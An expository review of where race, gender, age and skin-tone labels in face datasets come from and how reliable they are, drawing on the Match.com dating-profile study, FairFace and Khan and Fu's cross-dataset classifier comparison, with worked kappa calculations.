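# Self-reported and annotator-perceived demographic labels in face datasets

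## Where demographic labels on faces come from and how their reliability is measured

A face dataset is a collection of photographs or video frames of people's faces, used to train and test software that recognises people, estimates their age or reads their expressions. Many of these datasets include demographic labels for each person's race or ethnicity, gender, age or skin tone. The labels come from four kinds of source. Self-reported labels come from the person pictured. Perceived labels come from an annotator, often a paid worker who never met the person, who judges by appearance. Administrative labels come from official records such as police files or election registers, regardless of who first entered them. Machine-inferred labels come from a classifier or a vision-language model, which generates text in response to an image and a question.

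The main use of these labels is the fairness audit, a test that compares a system's error rates across demographic groups. A recognition system that fails on 1% of photographs overall may fail on 0.5% for a group containing eight-ninths of the people and on 5% for everyone else. Nobody can discover this without knowing who belongs to which group. Khan and Fu (2021) point out in *One Label, One Billion Faces* that anyone who measures fairness in practice has to refer to groups that exist in the world, however loosely.

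Some scholars object to demographic labels altogether. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes have warned that racial categories in software reinforce the divisions they describe, and proposed that an algorithm should instead form "race-like" groups from patterns such as residential segregation. In *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019) share this concern but reject the proposal. They argue that readers would take the new groups for races anyway, and that groups that make sense for housing may mean little in a criminal court. People also continue to treat one another according to race, whatever the software does.

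### One photograph, four answers

The table gives the labels that each source might attach to an invented photograph showing the head and shoulders of a person in a suit jacket, outdoors in bright afternoon sun. The skin tone row uses the Monk Skin Tone scale, which has ten colour swatches from lightest (1) to darkest (10).

| | Self-reported | Perceived | Administrative | Machine-inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
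| Race | American Indian | White | Hispanic | Latino |
| Gender | Non-binary | Woman | Female | Woman |
| Age | 44 | 35–39 | 44 | 38 |
| Skin tone | 6 | 4 | no entry | 5 |

No one assigned these labels carelessly. The person ticked the box that fits their family and tribe, while the annotator saw only a sunlit face and a jacket. The record comes from a traffic arrest at which the officer relied on the surname, and the age was calculated from a date of birth. The classifier learned from faces labelled by other annotators, so it outputs the label those annotators would most probably have given. Only the age row can be checked against a fact, and even there 35–39 may be a good estimate of apparent age, meaning how old the person looks.

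### The dimensions of race

Race is harder to label because the word covers several things. The sociologist Wendy Roth distinguished six of them in *The multiple dimensions of race* (2016): racial identity, racial self-classification, observed race, reflected race, phenotype and racial ancestry. Hanna and colleagues brought her scheme into research on algorithmic fairness but left out ancestry, because geneticists and sociologists have criticised the use of "race" for genetic descent.

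Racial identity is the group a person feels part of, and it can be measured with an open-ended question. Self-classification is the category a person picks from the options on a form. Observed race is the race other people take someone to be. Hanna and colleagues distinguish observations based on appearance alone from those that also draw on cues such as accent or surname. Reflected race is the race a person believes others see. Phenotype covers physical traits such as skin colour, hair texture and the shape of the eyes and lips. The US census moved from observed race to self-classification in 1960, when it began asking people to state their own race instead of relying on interviewers' judgement.

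A self-reported label in a face dataset usually records self-classification, because participants choose from a list of categories. A perceived label records observed race, judged from appearance alone. *Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* (Khan and Stinson, 2025) therefore uses the term "observed race" when working with FairFace, a large set of photographs whose race labels came from annotators. Skin tone is part of phenotype, no matter who judges it. A machine-inferred label reproduces the dimension its training labels recorded, though Hanna and colleagues note that observed race and phenotype are hard to distinguish for software with access only to pixels.

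How an administrative race label should be interpreted depends on who recorded it. *UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) presents a face recognition benchmark built from videos of elected Brazilian politicians, with race labels taken from electoral court records in which candidates declare their own race. In police records, the label may come from the person, another state record or an officer's judgment of their appearance. In the dispute over whether the COMPAS score for predicting reoffending treated Black defendants unfairly, the race labels came from a Florida sheriff's office. Jeff Larson, one of the journalists who published the COMPAS analysis, told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had classified people.

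None of the four sources captures reflected race, which requires a separate question. The 2016 US Survey of Prison Inmates included one, and *Self-identified Race and Ethnicity and How this is Perceived* compares the answers with the race that 23,010 prisoners gave for themselves. Overall, 30% thought others would describe them differently, including 12% of White prisoners, 16% of Black prisoners and 77% of American Indian and Alaska Native prisoners.

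Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026), in *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, tested whether one dimension of race is the right one to use. Their data came from a US survey that has followed the same people since 1979 and has four measures of their race. They coded the measures in 29 ways and checked how well each accounted for five outcomes, from wages to school suspension. The best measure changed with the outcome, with gender and with the statistic used to judge the fit. The variable that the survey's guide recommends, from a 1978 screening interview, was never the best. The screening interviewers had instructions to code people of Filipino descent as Hispanic.

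### What goes wrong with each source

Self-report fails most plainly when people decline to answer. *Triangulating Differential Nonresponse by Race in a Telephone Survey* examined whether the women who refused to join the study were disproportionately Black. To find out, the researchers had to go back to women who had refused, approaching 238 to obtain 150 short interviews.

Those who do answer need an option that fits. The Brazilian census category *parda* has no equivalent on American or European forms. Diano and colleagues leave the word untranslated because "mixed-race" presupposes mixed descent, whereas the Brazilian category is based on looks and social perception. According to Lu, Ahmed and colleagues (2022), in *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research*, responses also shift with the phrasing of the question, the answer choices, the instructions and examples, and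 whether people answer on a written form or in an interview. The setting also affects answers. In a US study from the mid-1990s, 12% of adolescents reported a different race at school than at home.

People also misreport their traits on purpose. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, cite research finding that both men and women on dating websites overstated their height, men more often and by more. Such errors do not average out because they correlate with a demographic trait. Payment is another motive. Pew Research Center found that online polls which anyone can join for a reward attract "bogus respondents", who hurry through the questions and disproportionately claim to be young or Hispanic. In its 2023 comparison with benchmark figures, the average error for those two groups was nearly twice that for the whole population. Screening does not always help. In Pew's *No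 Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026), matching respondents to voter files increased the error because it removed genuine respondents. A face dataset that pays strangers online for their photographs and details gives people the same reason to lie. The incentives can be even stronger in official settings. Diano and colleagues caution that electoral quotas and public campaign funding may affect which category a Brazilian candidate declares.

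Finally, people's honest answers about their race can change over time. Lu and colleagues report that 6.1% of respondents in a US census analysis, some 9.8 million people, gave a different race in 2010 than in 2000. Of those who reported several races in 2000, only 40% did so again in a follow-up survey. Neither answer need be a mistake, but a dataset keeps only one, and its users treat it as permanent.

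Perceived labels vary with the observer and with what surrounds the face. Khan and Fu cite studies in which people's own racial identification affected how they classified others, and in which observers agreed less about faces that were neither White nor Black. In *Looking the Part*, Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011) made series of 13 computer-blended faces running from White to Black, dressed each face in either business clothes or a janitor's uniform, and asked participants to classify it as White or Black by pressing a key. Participants were more likely to choose "Black" when the face appeared with the uniform than with business clothes. The effect was modest but grew as the face became more ambiguous, and participants called the exact midpoint Black 60–70% of the time. In a second experiment, participants answered with a computer mouse. Even when they chose against the clothing, their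 hand movements curved towards the answer it suggested.

Lighting causes the most trouble for skin tone labels because a photograph records the light as well as the skin. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used a ten-page protocol that forbade annotators to reason from race or lighting, and showed reference images in low and normal light beside each face. Such precautions reduce the problem but do not remove it.

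Most annotation schemes also force each face into a single category. Khan and Fu observe that the four categories common in computer vision (East Asian, South Asian, White and Black) leave out the indigenous peoples of the Americas, have no clear place for people from the Middle East or North Africa, and cannot express mixed heritage. Adding categories can make them harder to tell apart. In a study with 19 raters, *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found 89–97% accuracy for White, Black and Asian faces, but the raters frequently confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. The boundaries between those groups may not be visible in a picture.

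Administrative labels retain the errors of whoever first entered them. For *Race and Ethnicity (Mis)measurement in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, Finlay, Luh and Mueller-Smith (2024) interviewed staff who manage justice records. Usually, the arresting officer's impression goes into the police incident report and later agencies copy it. Corrections are rare because staff regard them as legally or bureaucratically burdensome. The researchers then linked justice records to census and other government data, in which most entries come from the person or a relative. The labels conflicted for 17% of defendants and 10% of prison inmates. The rate is probably lower for inmates because they can often state their own race at intake. Five states' prison departments supplied no ethnicity data, so their figures include no Hispanic prisoners.

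The errors are more common for some groups than others. The US veterans' health system once had staff record race by observation, and *Transition to the new race/ethnicity data collection standards* compares those entries with what patients later reported. Staff had recorded as White 98% of the veterans who reported being White, but also 58% of those who reported being American Indian or Alaska Native. Some records cannot be reliably interpreted at all. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of German Credit, a widely used table of loan applicants from which nobody can reliably recover an applicant's sex. Researchers still use it to test for sex bias.

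Machine-inferred labels consistently reproduce biases in the classifier's training data. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) used a classifier to fill in missing age, gender and race labels, and averaged its predictions over all pictures of the same person. Averaging removes random errors but not consistent ones. For skin tone, the study labelled 902 people by hand because it trusted no automated method. Selecting examples by model agreement can also introduce bias. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) collected examples for race labelling by running three vision-language models over seven million image crops and accepting a label only where all three agreed with the category suggested by the caption. This rule favours people who look typical of a category, because it excludes those on whom the models disagree.

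### Reliability, validity and kappa

Reliability is how far repeated or independent labelling gives the same answer, and validity is how far a label captures the intended attribute. Jacobs and Wallach use a shorthand from political science, in which reliability is the question "can it be repeated?" and validity is the question "is it right?". They stress that validity is a matter of degree and needs argument and evidence. Reliability is easier to quantify than validity.

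The obvious number is the share of faces on which two raters agree, but some of that agreement would occur if both labelled at random. Kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters sort 100 faces into groups A and B and agree on 90 of them. Each puts 80 faces in A and 20 in B. If they had assigned labels at random in those proportions, both would choose A for 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the faces and B for 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Chance agreement is therefore 0.68, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22 / 0.32, or about 0.69. The raters disagreed on 10 faces, compared with the 32 expected by chance.

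The same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.80 if both raters split the faces evenly, because chance agreement is then only 0.50. Kappa values from datasets with different mixtures of people are therefore not directly comparable. A single figure also does not show which categories have less reliable labels. In the 80/20 example, the raters agreed on 75 faces in A and 15 in B, with five disputed faces in each direction. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, recommend computing agreement for each category, which here gives 75 / 80 = 94% for A and 15 / 20 = 75% for B. The smaller group's labels are much less reliable, and fairness audits often focus on the smaller group.

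With more than two raters, the usual practice is to average agreement over all pairs of raters, as in Fleiss' kappa. If four of five annotators choose the same label for a face, six of the ten possible pairs agree. If the vote is three to two, four pairs agree. When a dataset publishes only the consensus label, the single label kept after combining the annotators' answers, the labels for these two faces look equally certain.

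Agreement is harder to interpret on ordered scales. *Skin Tone in the Wild* compares the labels of three annotators, who chose exactly the same Monk tone for only 38.8% of faces but were within one step of each other for 88%. Two standard reliability coefficients for the same labels were 0.939 and 0.935. These are high because such coefficients treat a near miss as nearly right and rise when raters can tell the lightest faces from the darkest, which is easy. The 38.8% is the relevant figure for anyone who needs the exact tone. All of these figures cover only a validation subset, and a single expert labelled all 3,564 people in the dataset.

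High agreement between annotators does not establish that their labels are valid. This is clearest for artificially generated faces, because no person exists who could state a race, as *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) notes about its own generated images. For *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of artificial faces in pain and at rest, two annotators agreed perfectly on gender and age and reached a kappa of 0.92 on race. The paper correctly concludes that its labels are reliable, but the annotators were recognising the category that the image generator was supposed to produce, so their agreement is evidence only of shared expectations.

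Khan and Fu treat very high agreement about a racial group as a possible warning sign, because annotators may all be applying the same stereotype. Jacobs and Wallach describe a related mistake, in which researchers take a new measure as confirmed because it matches an older one that nobody has properly validated. If a hundred annotators all marked the person in the invented photograph as White, their answers would not lower kappa, and a second hundred might well give the same label. The label would then accurately record how strangers see that face. But an auditor who used it as the person's self-reported race would count an American Indian as White, and enough such cases can increase, reduce or hide the measured difference in error rates between two labelled groups.

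## Dating-site photographs: the race people stated and the race strangers saw

Members of online dating sites upload photographs and tick boxes to describe their race, so a researcher can have strangers label the same photographs and measure how often the two labels differ. *Shades of Race* (Feliciano, 2016) used such profiles to study how Americans assign race from appearance. Its coders worked much as crowd workers do when they label face datasets, choosing from a short list of categories for a photograph of someone they had never met.

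### Two labels for each profile

Between April and June 2011, research assistants collected profiles from the dating site Match.com of people who wanted opposite-sex dates and lived within 50 miles of Los Angeles, Chicago, Atlanta or New York. They aimed for 200 profiles for each combination of race, gender and region. The sample covers people who described themselves as White, Black or Latino, alone or together with other groups. The site offered nine options, and members could tick as many as they liked.

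Later, 29 undergraduates at a Southern California university labelled the photographs, with at least seven coding each profile. Their instructions were to ignore the rest of the profile and give their best guess of the person's race: White, Black, Latino, Asian, "other" or "don't know". Coders who chose "other", which included multiracial people, had to write in the races. Nobody in the sample identified only as Asian, but Feliciano kept that option so that the list would not reveal this.

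She kept a consensus label when at least 60% of the coders chose it, which with seven coders meant at least five matching answers. She put profiles without such a majority in an ambiguous group, along with 22 that the coders agreed were "other" or "Asian". She dropped five profiles with too few usable answers, leaving 4,676. A stricter threshold of 75% did not change her main findings.

Some of the mismatch between stated and perceived race comes from the forms, which gave daters and coders different options. A dater with a Black mother and a White father could tick two boxes, but a coder who guessed this correctly had to choose "other" and type an explanation.

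### How the labels compare

The table gives the consensus label for each group of daters. Percentages may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Race stated on the profile | Profiles | White | Black | Latino | Ambiguous or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White only | 1,458 | 93% | 0% | 1% | 6% |
| Black only | 1,336 | 0% | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Latino only | 1,158 | 5% | 3% | 81% | 11% |
| Black and White | 42 | 2% | 57% | 5% | 36% |
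| Black and Latino | 102 | 0% | 74% | 8% | 19% |
| Latino and White | 213 | 22% | 0% | 48% | 30% |
| Black and other groups | 221 | 6% | 71% | 5% | 18% |
| White and other non-Black groups | 93 | 48% | 3% | 15% | 33% |
| Other combinations | 53 | 8% | 9% | 60% | 23% |

The strangers who coded the photographs nearly always agreed with people who ticked only Black or only White, but agreed less often with Latino daters. Of the 724 people who ticked more than one group, the coders gave 544, or three quarters, a single label of White, Black or Latino. In the whole sample, the coders reached a consensus on "other", the only answer that allowed for mixed heritage, for just three profiles.

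These errors run in particular directions, whereas careless coding would have scattered them across the categories. No Black and Latino dater was labelled White, and nine times as many were labelled Black as Latino. Coders agreed almost as much on a label that left out half of what the dater had stated as on one that matched it. On average, 77% chose Black for a Black and Latino dater, and 80% chose Latino for a dater who had ticked only Latino.

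The consensus labels hide some of the coders' disagreement. On average, 11% of coders saw a Latino dater as White, but only 5% of Latino daters ended up with the label White. Discarding all the ambiguous faces from a dataset would remove 1% of the people who ticked only Black, 6% of those who ticked only White, 11% of those who ticked only Latino and 25% of those who ticked several groups.

Although 98% of Black daters were labeled Black, not everyone labeled Black had ticked only that box. The percentages in the table imply that about 1,613 daters received the label, of whom 1,310, or 81%, had ticked only Black. Most of the others had ticked Black along with something else. The 81% figure depends on how Feliciano built her sample, with similar numbers of Black, White and Latino profiles. But a fairness audit that used perceived labels would compare different groups of people than one that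 used stated labels.

### Skin colour, lips and hair

The coders also rated each person's skin on a ten-point guide showing hands of different colours, and judged nose shape, lip shape and hair type. Feliciano then estimated how much each feature changed the probability of a label, holding the other features, age, gender and photo quality constant.

Skin colour had the largest effect on the label. Compared with light skin, dark skin raised the probability of the label Black by 76 percentage points and lowered that of White by 50. Medium skin raised the probability of Latino by 24 points and lowered that of White by 34. Full lips raised the probability of Black by 11 points and lowered that of White by 16, compared with lips whose shape the coders disagreed on. Braided or kinky hair lowered the probability of White by 30 points, but nearly all of that went to the ambiguous group, and the probability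 of Black rose by only 6 points. Nose shape made no measurable difference.

Coders were split on people with conflicting features. For a person with light skin, full lips and braided or kinky hair, the model predicts a 74% chance of an ambiguous result, 15% for Black and none for White. For a person with dark skin, thin lips and straight hair, it predicts 50% for Black, 28% for Latino and 22% for an ambiguous result.

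Skin colour also explains much of how strangers labelled people of mixed heritage. A Black and Latino dater had a 76% chance of being labelled Black overall, but only 8% with medium skin. For someone who stated Black and White, medium skin doubled the chance of an ambiguous result, from 33% to 66%. For White daters, medium skin lowered the chance of being labelled White from over 90% to 63%. Feliciano concludes that strangers now apply a "dark-skin rule" in place of the historical one-drop rule, under which any known African ancestry made a person Black.

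The size of these effects is less certain than their direction. Feliciano acknowledges that the same coders judged both race and skin, and that a coder who has decided someone is Black may rate their skin as darker. She also had to widen her light and dark bands because at first no dark-skinned dater was labelled White and no light-skinned dater was labelled Black, so the model could not estimate the effects. She says the wider bands understate the effect of skin colour.

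### Who did the labelling

The coders' own gender and race also affected the labels. In Feliciano's model, the probability of the label White is 18% for an all-male panel and 34% for an all-female panel. For the label Latino, it is 45% and 20%. These figures need caution because only five of the 29 coders were men and each profile had at least seven coders, so the all-male estimates are extrapolations.

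As the share of Black coders increased from zero to 60%, the predicted chance of an ambiguous result rose from 8% to 19%, and the label White became less common. But only two coders gave their race as Black, too few to make up 60% of any panel. A larger share of Asian coders slightly raised the chance of the label Latino, from 21% to 25%. The chance of the label Black did not depend on the coders' race, and Feliciano found no tendency for coders to label people as members of their own group.

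Other studies disagree on this last point. According to Feliciano, Harris's *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2002) found that White, Asian and multiracial observers tended to see their own group in photographs, though Harris had chosen the photographs for their ambiguity. Duke Today's *How People Perceive Multiracial Faces Isn't Always So Black and White* (2023) describes research in which Black children labelled multiracial faces White more often than Black, and did so more strongly than biracial children. Parents tended to show the same pattern as their children. In the dating study, by contrast, Black coders made a White label less likely. There is good evidence that labels depend on who the annotator is, but not enough to correct a label based on the annotator's race.

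### Interviewers and the 50% figure

Feliciano compares her results with those in Saperstein's *Double-Checking the Race Box* (2006), which used the General Social Survey, an in-person survey of US adults. Feliciano reports that interviewers' classifications in that survey matched the self-reports of over 97% of people who called themselves Black or White, but only 50% of those who identified as "other". Meyers, Gaither and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting biracial identity strength*, instead give the 50% as the figure for biracial and multiracial people.

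The survey data probably come from its 2000 round, which *Aspects of Measuring Race* (Smith, 2001) describes. Interviewers in that round recorded each person as White, Black or "other", so "other" included Asians, American Indians and many Hispanics, whether or not they had mixed heritage. Only 5.5% of respondents named more than one race when they could. The 50% figure therefore covers everyone outside the two largest categories and is not comparable with the dating-site results for people who ticked several boxes.

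Smith himself calculated agreement starting from the interviewer's label. Of the people whom interviewers recorded as "other", 58% had described themselves that way, compared with 98% for White and 97% for Black. Interviewers were also poor judges of when they were wrong. Nine in ten said they had no doubt about their classification, but only 65% of the "other" labels given without doubt matched what the person had said. Storing annotators' confidence beside their labels in a dataset would not catch errors of this kind.

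The list of options may explain much of the difference in how strangers labelled Latinos. None of the survey's race questions listed Hispanic as a race. Interviewers recorded 61% of Hispanic respondents as White and 27% as Hispanic, while the respondents answered White 44% of the time and Hispanic 34%. Feliciano's coders had "Latino/Hispanic" on their list and applied it to 81% of the daters who had ticked only that box. Self-reported labels depend on the form too. According to *What Race Am I?* (2025), 42% of Latino adults chose "Some Other Race" in the last US census and 20% chose White. The Match.com profiles do not show whether someone who ticked both Latino and White had parents from each group or was following the census, which treats Latino as an ethnicity and White as a race.

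These differences affect measured gaps between groups. Saperstein found that observed and self-reported race gave substantively different explanations of income inequality, because people with conflicting labels also differed in age, education and immigrant generation. Feliciano and Robnett (2013), in *How external racial classifications shape Latino dating choices*, found something similar in over 6,000 dating profiles. Latinos whom strangers saw as White were the most likely to rule out Black partners and accept White ones, and the reverse held for those seen as Black. An analysis using only self-reported labels would have combined both into a single Latino group.

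### Giving coders a multiracial option

When Ma, Kantner and Wittenbrink (2020), in *Chicago Face Database*, let raters label faces "biracial or multiracial", raters chose that option about 10% of the time. The study used studio portraits of 88 people who identified as multiracial and had parents of mixed background, and each of 499 online raters labeled ten of them. The most common answer was Latino, at 26%, although most of the people pictured reported Asian and European ancestry. Earlier experiments that Ma and colleagues review found that people often label computer blends of a Black and a White face Hispanic. On the dating site, an average of 15% of coders chose Latino for someone who had ticked Black and White.

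The answer options still affect which single race annotators assign to a person. Young, Sanchez and colleagues (2021), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Hypodescent Patterns*, pooled 55 results on whether people place those of mixed heritage in the lower-status group. Participants did so when they had to choose between two races, but not when they had several options. The tendency also appeared for pictures of men but not for pictures of women. Feliciano's data do not fit this gender pattern very well, because with stated race and skin colour held constant, her coders were more likely to label a face Black than to leave it ambiguous when the dater was a woman than when the dater was a man.

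Looking at a photograph more carefully is unlikely to reveal what the person would have said about their race. Meyers and colleagues photographed 33 people who identified as Black and White and asked them how important their race was to their sense of self. Raters who saw the photographs could not infer the answers from how Black or White a person looked.

### How far the figures travel

The daters chose their own photographs to attract a partner. Feliciano suggests that their clothes or hairstyle may have signalled the race they wanted others to see, and that they may have ticked extra race boxes to appeal to more people. Feliciano also acknowledges that a few coders may have read the profile text, which states the dater's race. That would have inflated the agreement between stated and perceived race.

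The near-perfect figures for Black and White daters also come from a sample that included no one who identified only as Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander or Middle Eastern. In a US health survey that Lu and colleagues cite, observers' labels matched the self-reported race of 96% of Black and 98% of White respondents but 35% of Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders. The profiles date from 2011, and the coders came from one campus where about half the students were Asian and fewer than 2% were Black.

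How often strangers' labels match a person's stated race can depend on the strangers' country. Osanami Törngren, Nyström and Moriuchi (2026), in *What is socially constructed about race?*, showed 24 American faces to students in the US, Sweden and Japan. They chose people whose stated race matched how earlier raters had seen them, so the faces should have been easy to label. For Asian and White faces, the students' labels matched self-report 87–97% of the time in all three countries. For Latino faces, agreement was 52% in the US, 47% in Sweden and 33% in Japan, and many students chose "Middle Eastern" or "Mixed", which were not among the original self-report categories. For Black faces, agreement was 81% in the US, 78% in Sweden and 55% in Japan, where students often chose Latino. The researchers note that Brazilians are among Japan's largest minorities, as Syrians and Iraqis are in Sweden.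 With only 21 American and 22 Japanese students, differences of a few points mean little, but the gap between the US and Japan for Black faces is too large to dismiss.

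## FairFace and three other datasets: race assigned from photographs

Each dating-site photograph came with the race its subject had stated. Most large face datasets have no self-reported race. Their makers gathered pictures from the web and had strangers or software assign a race to each face, so nobody can compare those labels with what the people would have said. Researchers can still compare such datasets with one another, or test a classifier trained on the labels against the few photographs whose subjects did state a race.

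### How FairFace got its labels

*FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2019) assembled 108,501 faces, mostly from Flickr, because existing public datasets were overwhelmingly White. It adapted the US census categories into seven groups. Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian became separate groups on the grounds that they "look clearly distinct". Latino, which the census treats as an ethnicity, became a race that workers could judge from a face. White and Black were the other two groups. Kärkkäinen and Joo dropped Native Americans and Pacific Islanders because they found so few examples of either. The American Indian in the invented photograph could have entered FairFace only under another group's label.

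The labelling went as follows:

1. Software detected faces in randomly chosen Flickr photographs, and workers labelled a first batch of 7,125.
2. Kärkkäinen and Joo used that batch to estimate the racial mix of each country's photographs, and varied the number of pictures they took from each country accordingly. Once they had enough White faces, they stopped sampling from the US and Europe.
3. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, gave the race, gender and age group of each face. Any answer that at least two of them shared became the label.
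4. When all three answers differed, three new workers labelled the face. If they did not agree either, Kärkkäinen and Joo discarded it.
5. They trained a classifier on the resulting labels and ran it over the same faces. Wherever its prediction differed from the workers' label, they checked the face by hand.

The two-out-of-three rule accepts doubtful labels. Suppose 40% of workers would call a certain face Latino, 30% Middle Eastern and 30% White. Three random workers would produce a majority for some label 78% of the time, but a majority for Latino only 35% of the time. Feliciano's rule for the dating-site photographs, which required five matching answers from seven coders, would have left the same face without a label about 85% of the time.

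The check in step 5 catches slips, such as a worker pressing the wrong button, but not mistakes that workers make consistently, because the classifier learned from their answers and makes the same mistakes.

Kärkkäinen and Joo tested their classifier on pictures from Twitter, news outlets and a study of protests. Mechanical Turk workers had labelled these pictures too. The classifier's accuracy on gender differed by less than one percentage point between White and non-White faces. This difference measures how evenly the classifier agreed with workers' judgments of gender across groups that workers had also defined by appearance. If the workers misjudged someone's gender and the classifier got it right, the test counted the classifier as wrong.

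### One classifier for each dataset

Khan and Fu compared FairFace with three other datasets that researchers use to study racial bias. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) has 20,000 pictures of 800 people from an older collection, VGGFace2. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has about 40,000 pictures of 11,400 people from MS-Celeb-1M, a web collection of celebrities. Labeled Ancestral Origin Faces in the Wild (LAOFIW) has about 9,900 faces, one per person. According to Khan and Fu, such datasets typically begin as a collection of faces, and annotators then assign each one a race from its physical features.

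The original annotators were not available to label one another's pictures, so Khan and Fu trained an image classifier on each dataset to stand in for them. If a dataset's annotators often labeled a certain kind of face White, its classifier should learn to do the same. Khan and Fu merged FairFace's East and Southeast Asian groups so that all four datasets had the same categories: Black, White, Asian and South Asian. They cropped and aligned the faces in the same way, trained each classifier on 80% of its dataset, and ran all four classifiers on every dataset. The table shows how often each classifier's output matched each dataset's labels.

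| Classifier trained on | BFW | FairFace | LAOFIW | RFW | Average on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 90.3% | 64.1% | 71.4% | 81.1% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 77.9% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 83.0% | 64.4% | 80.9% | 82.0% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 89.5% | 74.8% | 78.1% | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The BFW classifier dropped the most, from 90.3% on its own data to an average of 72.2% on the other datasets. Some of that drop is unrelated to annotators' rules. BFW has 25 pictures of each person, and Khan and Fu suggest that repeated faces made BFW and RFW easy for classifiers trained on them. The datasets also differ in difficulty. Classifiers trained on other datasets averaged 68% on FairFace, compared with 83% on BFW and RFW, and the FairFace classifier did slightly better on RFW than on its own data.

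The rest of the drop may have occurred because annotators applied different rules to similar faces, or because a classifier was tested on faces unlike any in its training data. To separate these explanations, Khan and Fu split each dataset into three parts, trained a classifier on each part and measured how well the three agreed on the other datasets' faces. Although each classifier was trained on only a third of a dataset, their average kappa was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than that of the four classifiers trained on whole datasets, except for LAOFIW, whose three classifiers agreed less. Khan and Fu infer that the datasets' rules conflict, but the evidence doesn't establish this. Three parts of one dataset also share the same kinds of people and pictures, so their classifiers would tend to make the same guess about an unfamiliar face.

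BFW provides a better argument because it has 25 pictures of each person. Four classifiers labeled every picture, so each person received 100 labels. The classifiers agreed on nearly every picture of some people and disagreed on many pictures of others. If bad lighting or odd angles caused the disagreement, it would be spread fairly evenly across people.

The classifiers disagreed more often in some categories than in others. Averaged over the four datasets, kappa between them was 0.78 for faces labelled Black, 0.73 for Asian, 0.645 for South Asian and 0.615 for White. Within individual datasets, it ranged from 0.44 for White faces in FairFace to 0.90 for Black faces in RFW.

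### Stereotype or noise

Khan and Fu suspected that the datasets contained a wide range of White and South Asian faces but only a narrow range of Black and Asian ones. To test this, they chose eight ethnic groups, two for each racial category, from places far apart. They collected pictures of these groups by hand from lists of public figures, ethnic festivals and the work of travel photographers, then ran the four classifiers on the pictures.

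| Group | Region | Faces | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambian | West Africa | 46 | 0.89 |
| Ethiopian | East Africa | 49 | 0.58 |
| Korean | East Asia | 34 | 0.96 |
| Filipino | Southeast Asia | 32 | 0.47 |
| Icelandic | Northern Europe | 27 | 0.94 |
| Sardinian | Southern Europe | 36 | 0.49 |
| Bengali | Eastern South Asia | 47 | 0.70 |
| Balochi | Western South Asia | 27 | 0.35 |

Random noise would have affected both groups in each pair about equally. Khan and Fu conclude that each category rests partly on a stereotype that some ethnic groups fit and others do not. They also found that the classifiers were most likely to agree on White people who were blond. On the Ethiopian result, they point out that most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa. If the datasets lean towards pictures from the US, their Black faces will include few East Africans.

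The samples are small, and Khan and Fu give no margins of error. A rough worst-case calculation, which treats the faces as independent and assumes chance agreement of one in four, gives a 95% margin of about ±0.25 for the Balochi figure and ±0.17 for the Ethiopian one. The difference within every pair is still larger than its margin. Korean and Filipino faces differ by 0.49 ± 0.24, and Gambian and Ethiopian faces by 0.31 ± 0.20. The difference between Bengali and Balochi faces, 0.35 ± 0.30, exceeds its margin by the least. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the differences, but the samples are too small to rank the Ethiopian, Sardinian and Filipino results against one another.

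When nearly every label in a group is the same, chance agreement is close to 1, so the ordinary kappa formula applied to 34 Korean faces alone would give a value near zero rather than 0.96. Khan and Fu almost certainly estimated chance agreement from a wider mix of faces or fixed it in advance. They mainly compare the values with one another.

The choice of pictures is a bigger concern than their number. Several faces from one festival or one photographer are not independent, and a group with mostly travel photographs may differ in lighting, headwear and age from a group with mostly sports portraits. The experiment also cannot distinguish annotators' stereotypes from gaps in the collection. Classifiers may assign different races to Ethiopian faces because annotators disagreed about them or because the data contained hardly any. Either way, an audit's single error rate for "Black" may be a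 poor estimate of the error rate for Ethiopians.

Nobody asked the people pictured for their race, so a low kappa does not mean that a particular classifier was wrong. A Baloch person, for example, might reject all four categories.

### Who the labellers are

The labels may also depend on who the workers are. For *Investigating Labeler Bias in Face Annotation for Machine Learning* (2023), Haliburton, Ghebremedhin and colleagues chose 56 FairFace portraits, four for each combination of sex and FairFace's seven groups. They recruited 98 online workers with the same balance of sex and ethnicity and showed each worker 14 portraits. The workers estimated each person's income on a slider from "low" to "high" and rated their warmth, competence, status and competitiveness. The workers did not label race, so the study shows how a face's apparent race affects other judgements about it.

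The portrait's ethnicity accounted for 35% of the variation in income estimates that other factors left unexplained. The worker's own ethnicity had no overall effect, but workers of different ethnicities rated the same groups differently, and this combined effect accounted for 14%. The weakness was that FairFace's workers had assigned the portraits' ethnicities, so the study compared one set of strangers' impressions with another.

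For a follow-up in *Uncovering labeler bias in machine learning annotation tasks*, Haliburton, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) collected 56 new passport-style photographs from people who stated their own ethnicity and sex, and repeated the experiment with 98 workers. The subject's ethnicity still had the largest effect on income estimates, at 27%. Unlike in the first study, the worker's ethnicity also had an overall effect, and the combined effect of the two was significant only for competitiveness, and then barely. Each study used only eight faces per ethnicity, so some of the difference between groups may reflect the particular people photographed.

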